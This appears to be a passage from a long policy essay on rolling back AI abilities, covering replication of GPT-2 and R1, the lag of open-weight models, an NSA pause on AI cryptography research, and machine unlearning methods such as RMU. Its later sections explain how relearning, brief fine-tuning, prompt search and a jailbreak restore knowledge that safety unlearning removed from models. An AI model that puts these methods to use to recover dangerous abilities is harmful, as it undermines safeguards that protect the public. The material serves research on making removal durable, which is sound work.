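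Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that two students with no experience of language modelling had shown it wasn't. The students had somewhat more help than this suggests, because Grover's developers had already solved and published most of the engineering. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt, describes a long struggle with Google's chips and software, whose documentation was spread confusingly across overlapping articles and examples.

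OpenAI released the full model on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay had kept a model of that quality from the public for about six months, until the students released theirs, so its last eleven weeks achieved little.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. It reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of problems from the AIME mathematics competition at the first attempt, while GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and it published graphs showing that the score rose with more training and longer reasoning. OpenAI did not explain how to reproduce the training and hid the model's reasoning, but the graphs showed other developers that the approach worked and that more training and longer reasoning would probably improve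 results further.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, with its weights and a paper describing the training. The core of the method is simple. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt *i* a reward, r_i, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

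A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the words in an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A_i is about 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time.

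DeepSeek first applied this method to its base model, V3, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added further stages that made the reasoning easier to read and the model more useful for other work.

DeepSeek later reported that the computing for R1's reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for V3. These figures exclude salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips. DeepSeek had also published V3's weights, so another developer could pay only for the reasoning stage.

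R1 may not be a pure example of rebuilding an ability from methods, since OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of copying its models' outputs. The reproductions that followed are better evidence that the method works without o1's answers. Within days, a team at Berkeley had used the method to teach a model with 3 billion weights an arithmetic game for less than $30. The skill was very narrow, and the result showed only that the basic mechanism was easy to reproduce.

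Matching DeepSeek on harder problems took more work, because the company had released neither its training data nor its training code. When a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published method to Qwen2.5-32B, the model at first scored 30 per cent on the AIME, compared with the 47 per cent DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. The team suspected that the paper left out important details and developed its own fixes, such as discarding problems that the model always or never solved. By March 2025 it had reached 50 per cent with half as many training steps as DeepSeek. It then published the code, the data and the fixes in a system called DAPO, so other developers no longer had to work out the fixes themselves.

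### How far behind the copies are

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by six months to a year, a range that Bengio and colleagues repeated in 2026. The lag is often shorter in individual comparisons. R1 followed o1 by four months. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Claude Opus 4.6, which it roughly matched on narrow cybersecurity tasks. In December an unnamed source cited estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

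These figures measure different things. The last compares countries, and many Chinese models are hosted. A model can also catch up on a popular test sooner than in everyday use. Some of the catching up comes from distillation, so the lag would probably be longer if developers had to rely on published methods alone. For planning a rollback, it seems reasonable to assume a lag of three months to a year for an ability that other developers want.

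The lag applies to well-funded developers, and everyone else has to wait for the price to fall. The best-documented case is again GPT-2. In January 2026 Karpathy spent $73 to train a model that beat it on a combined score from 22 tests, using eight chips for about three hours. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost roughly 600 times as much, so the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives a slightly faster decline, with a halving time of eight months, counting only better training methods.

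The table applies both rates to a hypothetical training run that costs $100 million today. It assumes that computing is the only cost and, in the eight-month column, that chip prices stay the same.

| Time from now | Halving every 8 months | Falling 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $35 million | $40 million |
| 2 years | $12.5 million | $16 million |
| 3 years | $4.4 million | $6.4 million |
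| 5 years | $0.55 million | $1 million |

The same arithmetic gives the time until a group with a budget B can afford a run that now costs C₀, if the price falls by a factor of *r* each year:

t = ln(C₀ / B) / ln r

At Karpathy's rate, a group with $1 million could afford the $100 million run after five years, and a pair of students with $50,000 could afford it after a little over eight.

The rates are less certain than they look in the table. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and nobody has tracked the cost of reproducing a much larger model for seven years. The figures also cover only the final, successful run, while a new team will waste some money on failed ones. But the two estimates are fairly close, even though they come from different kinds of evidence.

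The price also falls because people share their improvements. Many of the changes behind Karpathy's $73 run came from another open project, modded-nanogpt. If developers stopped publishing such improvements, outsiders would have to find them independently, and the price would probably fall more slowly, though cheaper chips would still lower it. Withholding new improvements would be easier than withdrawing an old paper, but thousands of researchers who get credit for publishing would have to cooperate.

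### New methods for old weights

Published methods can also improve models that people have already downloaded. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024, a week after OpenAI announced o1. In early 2025, fine-tuning the instruction-tuned version on the 1,000 s1 examples nearly doubled its AIME score, to 50 per cent, and the DAPO team reached the same score by applying reinforcement learning to the base version. Alibaba played no part in either improvement, and anyone who had kept the original weights could have made them.

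The same should be true of larger models. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, when no public recipe for a reasoning model existed. A test of its mathematical reasoning on release day would have measured what people could get it to do with the methods available then. If every newer model disappeared tomorrow, anyone with a copy of Llama 3.1 405B could still apply what researchers have learned since.

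Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. As more progress comes this way, tests run at release become a poorer guide to what the same weights will eventually be able to do. Better tools have a similar effect, since a model that can search the web or run programs can complete tasks it would fail with text alone.

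A developer can partly allow for later changes by others by improving the model before release and testing the result. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI examined how far people could alter it. According to Zhang, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading hosted model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks. This approach is much better than testing only the unaltered model, but the developer can use only the methods that exist at the time.

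Another answer is to judge whether to release a model by how much computing went into training it, since later methods may draw more out of a heavily trained model. This would prevent some releases of models that later turn out to be more capable than expected. It would also block harmless large models and miss small ones that are unusually good at something dangerous.

Old weights can be improved only so far. The s1 examples taught a model to use knowledge it already had, and a small model may lack the facts a task requires. Few people have a reason to improve an old model while newer open-weight models keep appearing. Old weights would matter much more after a successful ban on new releases, because people would have a strong reason to improve the best files they still had. The ban would have to leave a wide margin for how capable those files could become, and nobody can calculate that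 in advance.

### Whether unwritten skill can lapse

The most serious argument that a technology can be undone comes from the study of nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) challenges the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which exists only in people. If weapons design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last experienced designers would die without training successors. A later government would still have the documents but would need to reinvent much of the work.

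"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" draws on the history of the first bombs and on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. The basic idea of the bomb existed by early 1943, and the physicist Eugene Wigner thought building one would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plans for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, because turning the idea into a working device took a huge amount of engineering that the physicists had not foreseen.

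Copying the atomic bomb was also hard. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, still took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the original had taken. Part of that time was due to the difficulty of producing plutonium in a country ruined by war. Britain, which had scientists at Los Alamos, also took longer than the Americans and ended up with a significantly different design.

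MacKenzie and Spinardi admit three weaknesses in their argument. A later team would know that the bomb works, which would encourage it and help it focus. The team could also learn some of the skill from related trades, such as designing civilian reactors or shaping explosive charges. And there may be an easier way to build a crude weapon than any government has tried. They conclude that loss of skill would slow a new programme, perhaps enough for intelligence agencies to detect it. Disarmament, they add, would still require control of the nuclear material and governments that no longer wanted the weapons.

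AI development also depends on tacit knowledge. The DAPO team had DeepSeek's paper, plenty of computing power and experienced staff, but its first attempt still fell 17 points short of DeepSeek's score. Few people know how to keep a training run going for months on tens of thousands of chips, and much of what they know is probably not in any paper. If all such runs stopped for twenty years, whoever restarted them would make many expensive mistakes.

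The comparison with the bomb doesn't hold for most AI abilities, because a training program is a complete set of instructions that a computer can carry out, including any tricks its writers never thought to explain. Fuchs's sketch still left Soviet engineers to make every part themselves. Gokaslan and Cohen could reuse Grover's settings without knowing why its developers had chosen them. A file of weights preserves even more, since someone who knows nothing about training can run it and get the finished skill.

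Relearning is also much faster. Weapons designers had to test their judgement with costly experiments and, eventually, a nuclear explosion. Someone learning reinforcement learning can run an experiment for $30, see the result the same day and try again. The DAPO team closed its 17-point gap within two months of DeepSeek's paper. The skill would also be unlikely to lapse, because people use the same techniques to train models for translation, medicine and advertising. That work would continue under a ban on one dangerous ability, just as civilian reactors preserve some of the knowledge needed to make bombs.

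AI may also make tacit knowledge less of a barrier in other fields. MacKenzie's book describes it as a major obstacle to building intelligent machines. According to Zhang, the best models in OpenAI's 2025 comparison, some of them open-weight, scored within five percentage points of the company's estimate for human experts on a test of practical biology. A written test can't show whether someone following a model's advice would succeed in the lab. But an earlier editorial in Nature reported researchers' suggestion that, while bomb-making skill was eroding, the reverse was happening with biological weapons. A model that can answer practical questions would add to that trend.

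The nuclear comparison is most useful for the largest models. Nuclear weapons programmes are hard to hide partly because they need large plants. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors peaked at 45,000. Leading AI models also need large, conspicuous facilities, so controlling the machines might sustain a halt for a while, and loss of skill would help a little. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, adds that lasting disarmament requires unravelling the whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs that supports the weapons. That is hard to imagine for an industry whose products hundreds of millions of people use every week.

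### The dispute over AI and cryptography

In December 2026 the US government's attempt to contain a new AI ability at an early stage became public. The ability was finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government. They said these were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the main *post-quantum* standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

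*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies believed they could plausibly break the internet's encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was alarmed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to the Reuters report carried by Geo News. Its two unnamed sources say Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one of them says Anthropic's has been on hold since October. The NSA is also considering rules that would require government security clearances for such sensitive work, let the agency see significant findings first and limit what commercial AI users can do. It is unclear whether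 these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose discoveries that threaten systems in use, since defenders need time to respond. But people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so research that finds weaknesses is also how the field learns what is safe. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

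Goldwasser's example is a set of results that Anthropic published on 30 November, separate from the secret ones. They describe a quantum attack on some lattice-based schemes, a leading type of post-quantum cryptography. She says the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten today's systems, and that knowing about it helps designers choose stronger schemes. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

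The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same objection more bluntly, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed. Security clearances could also exclude the many foreign experts who work for American AI companies. One of Reuters' sources said some cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

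OpenAI seems to support both sides. Its joint statement with Anthropic cites Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work happens and "who sees what when". The two positions are compatible if the government controls only who sees the findings, but not if it stops the research.

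Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, so a rival has to do the work itself. But to persuade organisations to replace vulnerable systems, the NSA and the companies had to announce that weaknesses exist, which gives other laboratories a good reason to look for them.

The case for a pause depends heavily on the risk of theft. If a foreign agency can read Anthropic's files, each new discovery may help attackers as soon as it helps defenders, so waiting would be safer. If the files are secure, a pause mostly gives competitors time to catch up. For example, if a Chinese developer were 90 days behind Anthropic in this field when the work stopped in October, it could reach the same point in January.

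Both American companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will presumably take longer. On that schedule, a rival could find the same weaknesses months before the move is complete. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no software update can remove them from the old systems. The ability to exploit them will matter until people stop relying on those systems, and even then an attacker may be able to read old messages that someone recorded.

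## Removing an ability from a trained model

Withdrawing a model or deleting its weights takes away everything the model can do, including the abilities its users value. Unlearning aims to remove one ability and keep the rest. If that worked reliably, a company could roll back a dangerous ability without withdrawing the product, and it could publish weights with less worry about who downloaded them.

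### A set to forget and a set to keep

Unlearning first attracted attention as a response to privacy laws. When someone asks a company to delete their records, the ideal result is the model the company would have had if it had never trained on those records. Retraining from scratch would achieve this, but it costs too much for a large model, so researchers look for ways to adjust the existing weights.

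Removing an ability is a vaguer task, because nobody has a complete list of the training documents that taught a model about viruses. The developer instead collects examples of the unwanted subject (the *forget set*) and examples of what the model should still know (the *retain set*). Most methods then train the model to lower a single quantity:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The second rises as the model changes on the retain set. The number α weights the second term. If α is too low, the model loses useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind, and if it is too high, the model hardly changes.

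### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), one of the most widely tested methods. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. RMU scrambles the activations when the text is about a dangerous subject and is designed to leave them unchanged otherwise.

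The developer picks one layer and a random direction, u, which stays fixed throughout training. Let M_new(t) be the activations for token *t* in the model that is changing, and M_old(t) the activations for the same token in an untouched copy. The two terms are

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

The double bars and the square denote the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. The constant *c* sets how large the target is. Li and colleagues found that unusually large activations in an early layer are hard for later layers to process.

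This invented example uses lists of two numbers, though a real list has thousands. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and *c* be 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token from a virology paper starts at (1, 2), which gives a forget loss of 25 + 36 = 61. Training moves it to (5, 7), where the loss is only 2. Suppose the same change in the weights also moves a token from an encyclopedia article from (3, 1) to (3.1, 0.9). That adds 0.02 to the retain loss, or 2 after multiplying by an α of 100. The total falls from 61 to 4, so training favours the change.

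Li and colleagues used biology papers and hacking-related documents from GitHub as their forget sets, and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They had also collected harmless texts on the same two subjects, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, since similar texts could reteach the model what it had just unlearned.

Other methods work on the model's outputs. *Gradient difference* runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting that text, while training normally on the retain set. *Maximising entropy* trains the model to treat every possible next token as equally likely on text from the forget set. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) treats the forget set as bad answers and trains the model away from them. Some methods instead estimate how individual training examples shaped the weights and try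 to reverse their influence, and others restrict the changes to a small part of the model.

### Measuring what has gone

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The final version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

The questions cover knowledge close to, or part of, the dangerous material, because a public list of questions about actual weapons would help attackers. To check that these questions were a reasonable substitute, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that experts had judged too sensitive to publish. The two models they tested scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

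They applied RMU to three open-weight models and used MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, to see what else had changed.

| Model | Biology before | Biology after | Cybersecurity before | Cybersecurity after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 44.0% | 28.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 49.7% | 29.0% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 52.0% | 30.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

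All three models ended up not far above guessing on the dangerous subjects and lost only one or two points on MMLU. That average understates the damage to neighbouring subjects, where the loss was concentrated. The treated Zephyr model kept its general biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. The team was unsure that the benefit of removing chemistry would justify the damage, so it didn't try.

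Some of the damage can be harder to predict. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that a model may store unrelated people, brands or concepts in overlapping activations, so removing one can damage its knowledge of another. The usual checks would miss this because they test only the targeted item and general performance. A malicious person could exploit the overlap by requesting the removal of something harmless in order to damage something else.

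A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one, because a model that can't answer the benchmark's questions probably can't help much with a weapon, while one that can may still be unable to put the steps together. But a low score doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it and no longer gives it in its answers.

### The relearning test

A *relearning test* tries to tell the two apart. Researchers train the treated model briefly, usually on some of the material it was supposed to forget, and then ask the questions again. If the knowledge returns much faster than a model could learn it for the first time, it was presumably still in the weights. One way to express the result is

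share returned = (accuracy after relearning − accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning)

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give suitable figures for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It answered 57.6 per cent of a set of WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly. RMU lowered this to 28.7 per cent, and relearning raised it to 54.6 per cent:

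(54.6 − 28.7) / (57.6 − 28.7) = 25.9 / 28.9 ≈ 90 per cent

Relearning restored nine-tenths of what the unlearning method RMU had apparently removed. A newer method in the same study lowered the model's score from 57.6 to 25.9 per cent, and relearning raised it to only 31.6 per cent, recovering 5.7 of the 31.7 points lost, or 18 per cent.

The relearning test can mislead in two ways. Sometimes the unlearning method has broken the whole model, and further training repairs it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one version of Zephyr-7B regained 16.5 points on the forgotten subject during relearning, but its general accuracy also rose from 26 to 55 per cent. Relearning might also teach the model the answers. A model that has just been trained on a set of facts will do well on questions about them whether or not it had learned them before.

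### Facts the attacker never supplied

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, dealt with the second difficulty by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and asking about others. They started from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that a developer trained a model in that world and then removed the date. If the removal was complete, the model's weights should give no clue to which world it came from. In symbols, the mutual information between the treated weights, U(θ), and the answer, Y, is zero:

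I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They collected nearly independent facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and unlearned all of them. They then split the facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the year of one event is little help in guessing the year of another, so a high score on the fifth group meant that the model had kept those facts despite the unlearning.

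Researchers tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They examined versions that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on other subjects. For facts from the model's original training, at least 88 per cent of the accuracy was recoverable after each method.

Deeb and Roger calculated that figure by dividing the treated model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining, so it overstates the share of lost accuracy that returned. If the original scored 60 per cent, a model that had regained nothing and was guessing at 25 per cent would still have a ratio of 42 per cent. A ratio of 88 per cent would mean a score of 52.8 per cent, with about 79 per cent of the lost accuracy regained. Even after this correction, the result still shows that most of the knowledge remained.

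They also checked whether the retraining itself taught the model the answers it was tested on. They invented random names and birthdays and retrained an ordinary model on four-fifths of them. It never scored above 31.2 per cent on the remaining fifth, so the retraining taught it little about people it hadn't seen.

The study's best results for unlearning came when the researchers first taught a model the same birthdays and then removed them. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers both held up well, with ratios below 35 per cent. Knowledge that a model has just acquired seems easier to remove than knowledge from its original training. Many researchers test unlearning on invented facts for convenience, which may make a method look more durable than it would be on real knowledge of viruses.

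Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25 per cent, retraining still recovered the unlearned dates.

### How little it took

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning with the ordinary safety training that teaches a model to refuse. They treated Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4 per cent on the biology questions, in three ways, then fine-tuned each version on ten examples unrelated to the dangerous material.

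| Treatment | Score after treatment | Score after brief unrelated training | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model dangerous biology, so the model must already have had that knowledge. RMU, which was designed to remove it, was easier to undo than refusal training, which isn't meant to remove knowledge. NPO took longer to undo, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by six points before any attack.

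Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's score in full, to 64.7 per cent, without changing its weights. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that RMU had hidden the knowledge, because the model couldn't have relearned it with its weights unchanged.

Users could also undo the removal by accident. A hospital that downloaded a treated model and fine-tuned it on its own records could bring back the dangerous knowledge without noticing, since it would have no reason to test for it.

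RMU's developers had reported more encouraging results. An automated search for prompts that would elicit an answer succeeded on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, but the model treated with RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500. The test used one question from each subject. The developers also acknowledged that fine-tuning could restore dangerous knowledge, and they recommended unlearning mainly for models that a company hosts itself.

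### Why the knowledge comes back

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation based on the geometry of a model's activations. As a model reads different texts, most of the variation in its activations runs along a few directions, which they call *dominant components*. The rest is spread thinly over many *minor components*. They found that existing unlearning methods mostly change the model along the dominant components. Different texts share these components, so training on almost any related text tends to push the model back along them. In their measurements, relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change along the dominant components, but much less of the change along the minor ones.

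Their simplified theory gives the share of the change along direction *k* that relearning reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−a × σ_k² × T)

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and *a* is a constant. A relearning run just long enough to reverse 90 per cent of the change along a dominant direction would reverse only about 2 per cent of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Reversing 90 per cent there would take a hundred times as many steps.

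This suggests subtracting the dominant components before calculating the forget loss, so that training has to make its changes elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Deeb and Roger's method, which retrains the model on some facts and then asks it about others. They got their best results by combining the subtraction with two earlier techniques. One pushes activations away from their original direction, and the other, called CIR, filters the dominant directions out of each weight update.

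| Questions | Method | Before | After unlearning | After relearning | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Cybersecurity | Combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |
| Biology | RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| Biology | Combination | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |
| Dates of events | RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |
| Dates of events | Combination | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 12% |

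After relearning, the model treated with both CIR and the minor-component method scored close to chance on biology. Its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 65.1 to about 64, while RMU lowered it to between 45 and 57. Much of the improvement came from CIR. On cybersecurity, CIR alone reduced the score after relearning from 55.8 to 37.2 per cent, and adding the minor-component method reduced it to 31.6 per cent. The minor-component method achieved much less without CIR.

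The combination also did better than CIR alone on two other 8- and 9-billion-weight models, so the result isn't specific to Llama. But the tests focus on relearning, and Xiao and colleagues warn against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee.

### Starting again from damaged weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* proposes the more drastic step of abandoning the old weights. If traces of an ability remain in them after unlearning, a developer can train a new model from random weights to imitate the treated model's outputs. The new model learns the treated model's behavior without inheriting the traces.

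Lee and colleagues tested this on small models they had trained. They trained one, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then tried to remove the Korean. They trained another on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Models that only went through unlearning quickly relearned what had been removed. New models trained to imitate the unlearned models relearned it far more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted material.

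Training a new model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one instead. They mixed each weight with random noise:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_treated + α × β × N

N is a random number, α sets how much of the old weight to discard (unrelated to the α in RMU), and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.5, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. The damaged model then learns from the treated one until it works properly again. More damage made the removal last longer, but the repair needed more computing. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing.

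This method saves a modest amount of computing. If retraining a large model took $100 million of computing and the same proportion held, removing one subject this way would cost $60 million to $80 million. The method saves a lot of sorting, because the developer has to label only about 0.01 per cent of the training data.

The results were weaker when the researchers tested a milder version on a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, using the WMDP questions. The model resisted relearning better than after ordinary unlearning, but its MMLU result was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they gave the model too little repair training, because they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as Google had used to train it. A company with its own data and machines could test that explanation.

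### Hidden, or only expensive to remove

In 2026 researchers still disagreed about how to interpret this evidence. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between a model that has stopped giving certain answers, a model whose internal representation of the subject has weakened, and a model that has truly forgotten. It counts only the last as removal, which it defines as equivalence to a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. None of the families of methods it reviews achieves this. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang and Lee, 2026) reports similar results for image classifiers. Most of the supposedly deleted information could be restored after most of the 12 unlearning methods it examined.

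On the other reading, the early methods were shallow and used few resources, and a developer that uses more can make the removal last. The experiments by Lee and by Xiao support this, as do several later ones. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a Zephyr model that had unlearned biology with NPO went from 26 to 63 per cent accuracy after relearning from 60 examples, while a hardened version reached only 36 per cent. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports less recovery in a 3-billion-weight Llama model after both deliberate relearning and harmless fine-tuning, with a small loss of general ability. The rule for updating the weights also matters. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), forgotten text rebounded more sharply after RMU when the researchers adjusted each weight separately than when they adjusted whole matrices together.

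Making the removal durable sometimes does serious damage to a model's other abilities. *SAUL* (2026) compares methods that had all pushed WMDP scores down to about 25 per cent. The model scored 41 per cent on MMLU after one method built to resist relearning, and about 54 per cent after the others. Some new methods don't last, including two that became less effective under relearning in *BLADE* (2026).

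The strict definition may be stricter than safety requires. Deeb and Roger themselves say that making knowledge hard enough to reach could be sufficient, although it is difficult to know when it is hard enough. A rollback similarly aims to make an ability harder to get back. The newer results suggest that lasting removal of factual knowledge from small models depends mainly on effort and care.

There are good reasons not to extend that conclusion to leading models yet. RMU looked robust in March 2024, but by October two separate teams had shown that it wasn't. The newest methods have mostly been tested in ways their own inventors chose. Deeb and Roger also tried a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and recovered the information after searching through enough training settings. The tested models are small, too. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses Zephyr-7B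 and Microsoft's Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights, and the largest model in the TRIAGE evaluation has 32 billion.

Skills are also harder to isolate than facts. Deeb and Roger's test needs facts that don't help anyone guess one another, and they acknowledge that an ability such as programming can't be divided into such facts. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can keep a general skill, such as a way of reasoning, long after it stops reproducing the examples that taught it. Lee's arithmetic experiment is evidence that a skill can be removed, but multiplication is unusually easy to separate from a model's other abilities. If Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws did grow out of its general programming ability, a forget set of hacking documents might remove the names of tools and techniques but leave most of the skill. A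 larger forget set would start to remove the programming ability that customers pay for.

### What a perfect removal would leave

Even if a developer solved all these problems and produced a model exactly like one never trained on the subject, someone with the weights could still teach it that subject. In Lee's experiments, models never trained on Korean also learned it when the researchers trained them on Korean text, only more slowly. At best, then, removal means that anyone who wants the ability must teach one new subject to an already capable model, which usually costs far less than training a model from scratch.

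For the invented criminal group, C, the cost of the cheapest surviving route, would depend on how much it cost to restore the ability. The group could run a leaked copy for $3,000. If the copy had gone through RMU and $100 of further training brought the ability back, the group would pay $3,100. If the removal lasted and the group had to spend $50,000 on collecting material and teaching the model, it would pay $53,000. That would deter many more people, although it is still less than the $150,000 cost of distilling a student. These figures assume that every copy the group can find has been treated.

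### Only treated copies change

That assumption usually fails once a model has spread. Unlearning produces a new file of weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. If Meta developed a perfect unlearning method tomorrow and applied it to Llama 3.1, everyone who had downloaded the model since 2024 would still have the original. Many businesses might switch to the treated version, and a regulator could perhaps order others to do so, but people who wanted the dangerous ability would have no reason to switch.

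Anyone holding a fine-tuned version, or a model distilled from the original, would also have to run the removal procedure on it and check that the procedure had worked. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite attacks that recover deleted data by comparing a model before and after unlearning, so publishing the altered model beside the original might even draw attention to what the developer wanted to hide.

A developer that hosts its model avoids these difficulties, because it can switch every customer to the treated model at once. Customers can't retrain the model unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. If it does, Li, Pan and colleagues suggest applying unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before the altered model is used.

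Removing an ability from a hosted model could protect it against jailbreaks. The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 only had to get past the safeguards, because the model behind them still had the ability. If a model had really lost an ability, a jailbreak could not expose it. Current methods give weaker protection. Łucki and colleagues found prompts that raised the RMU model's biology score from 29.9 to 53.9 per cent, though finding them required access to the weights, which a hosted model's customers don't have. In *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) recommend combining unlearning with filters and careful choice of training data, because each fails in a different way.

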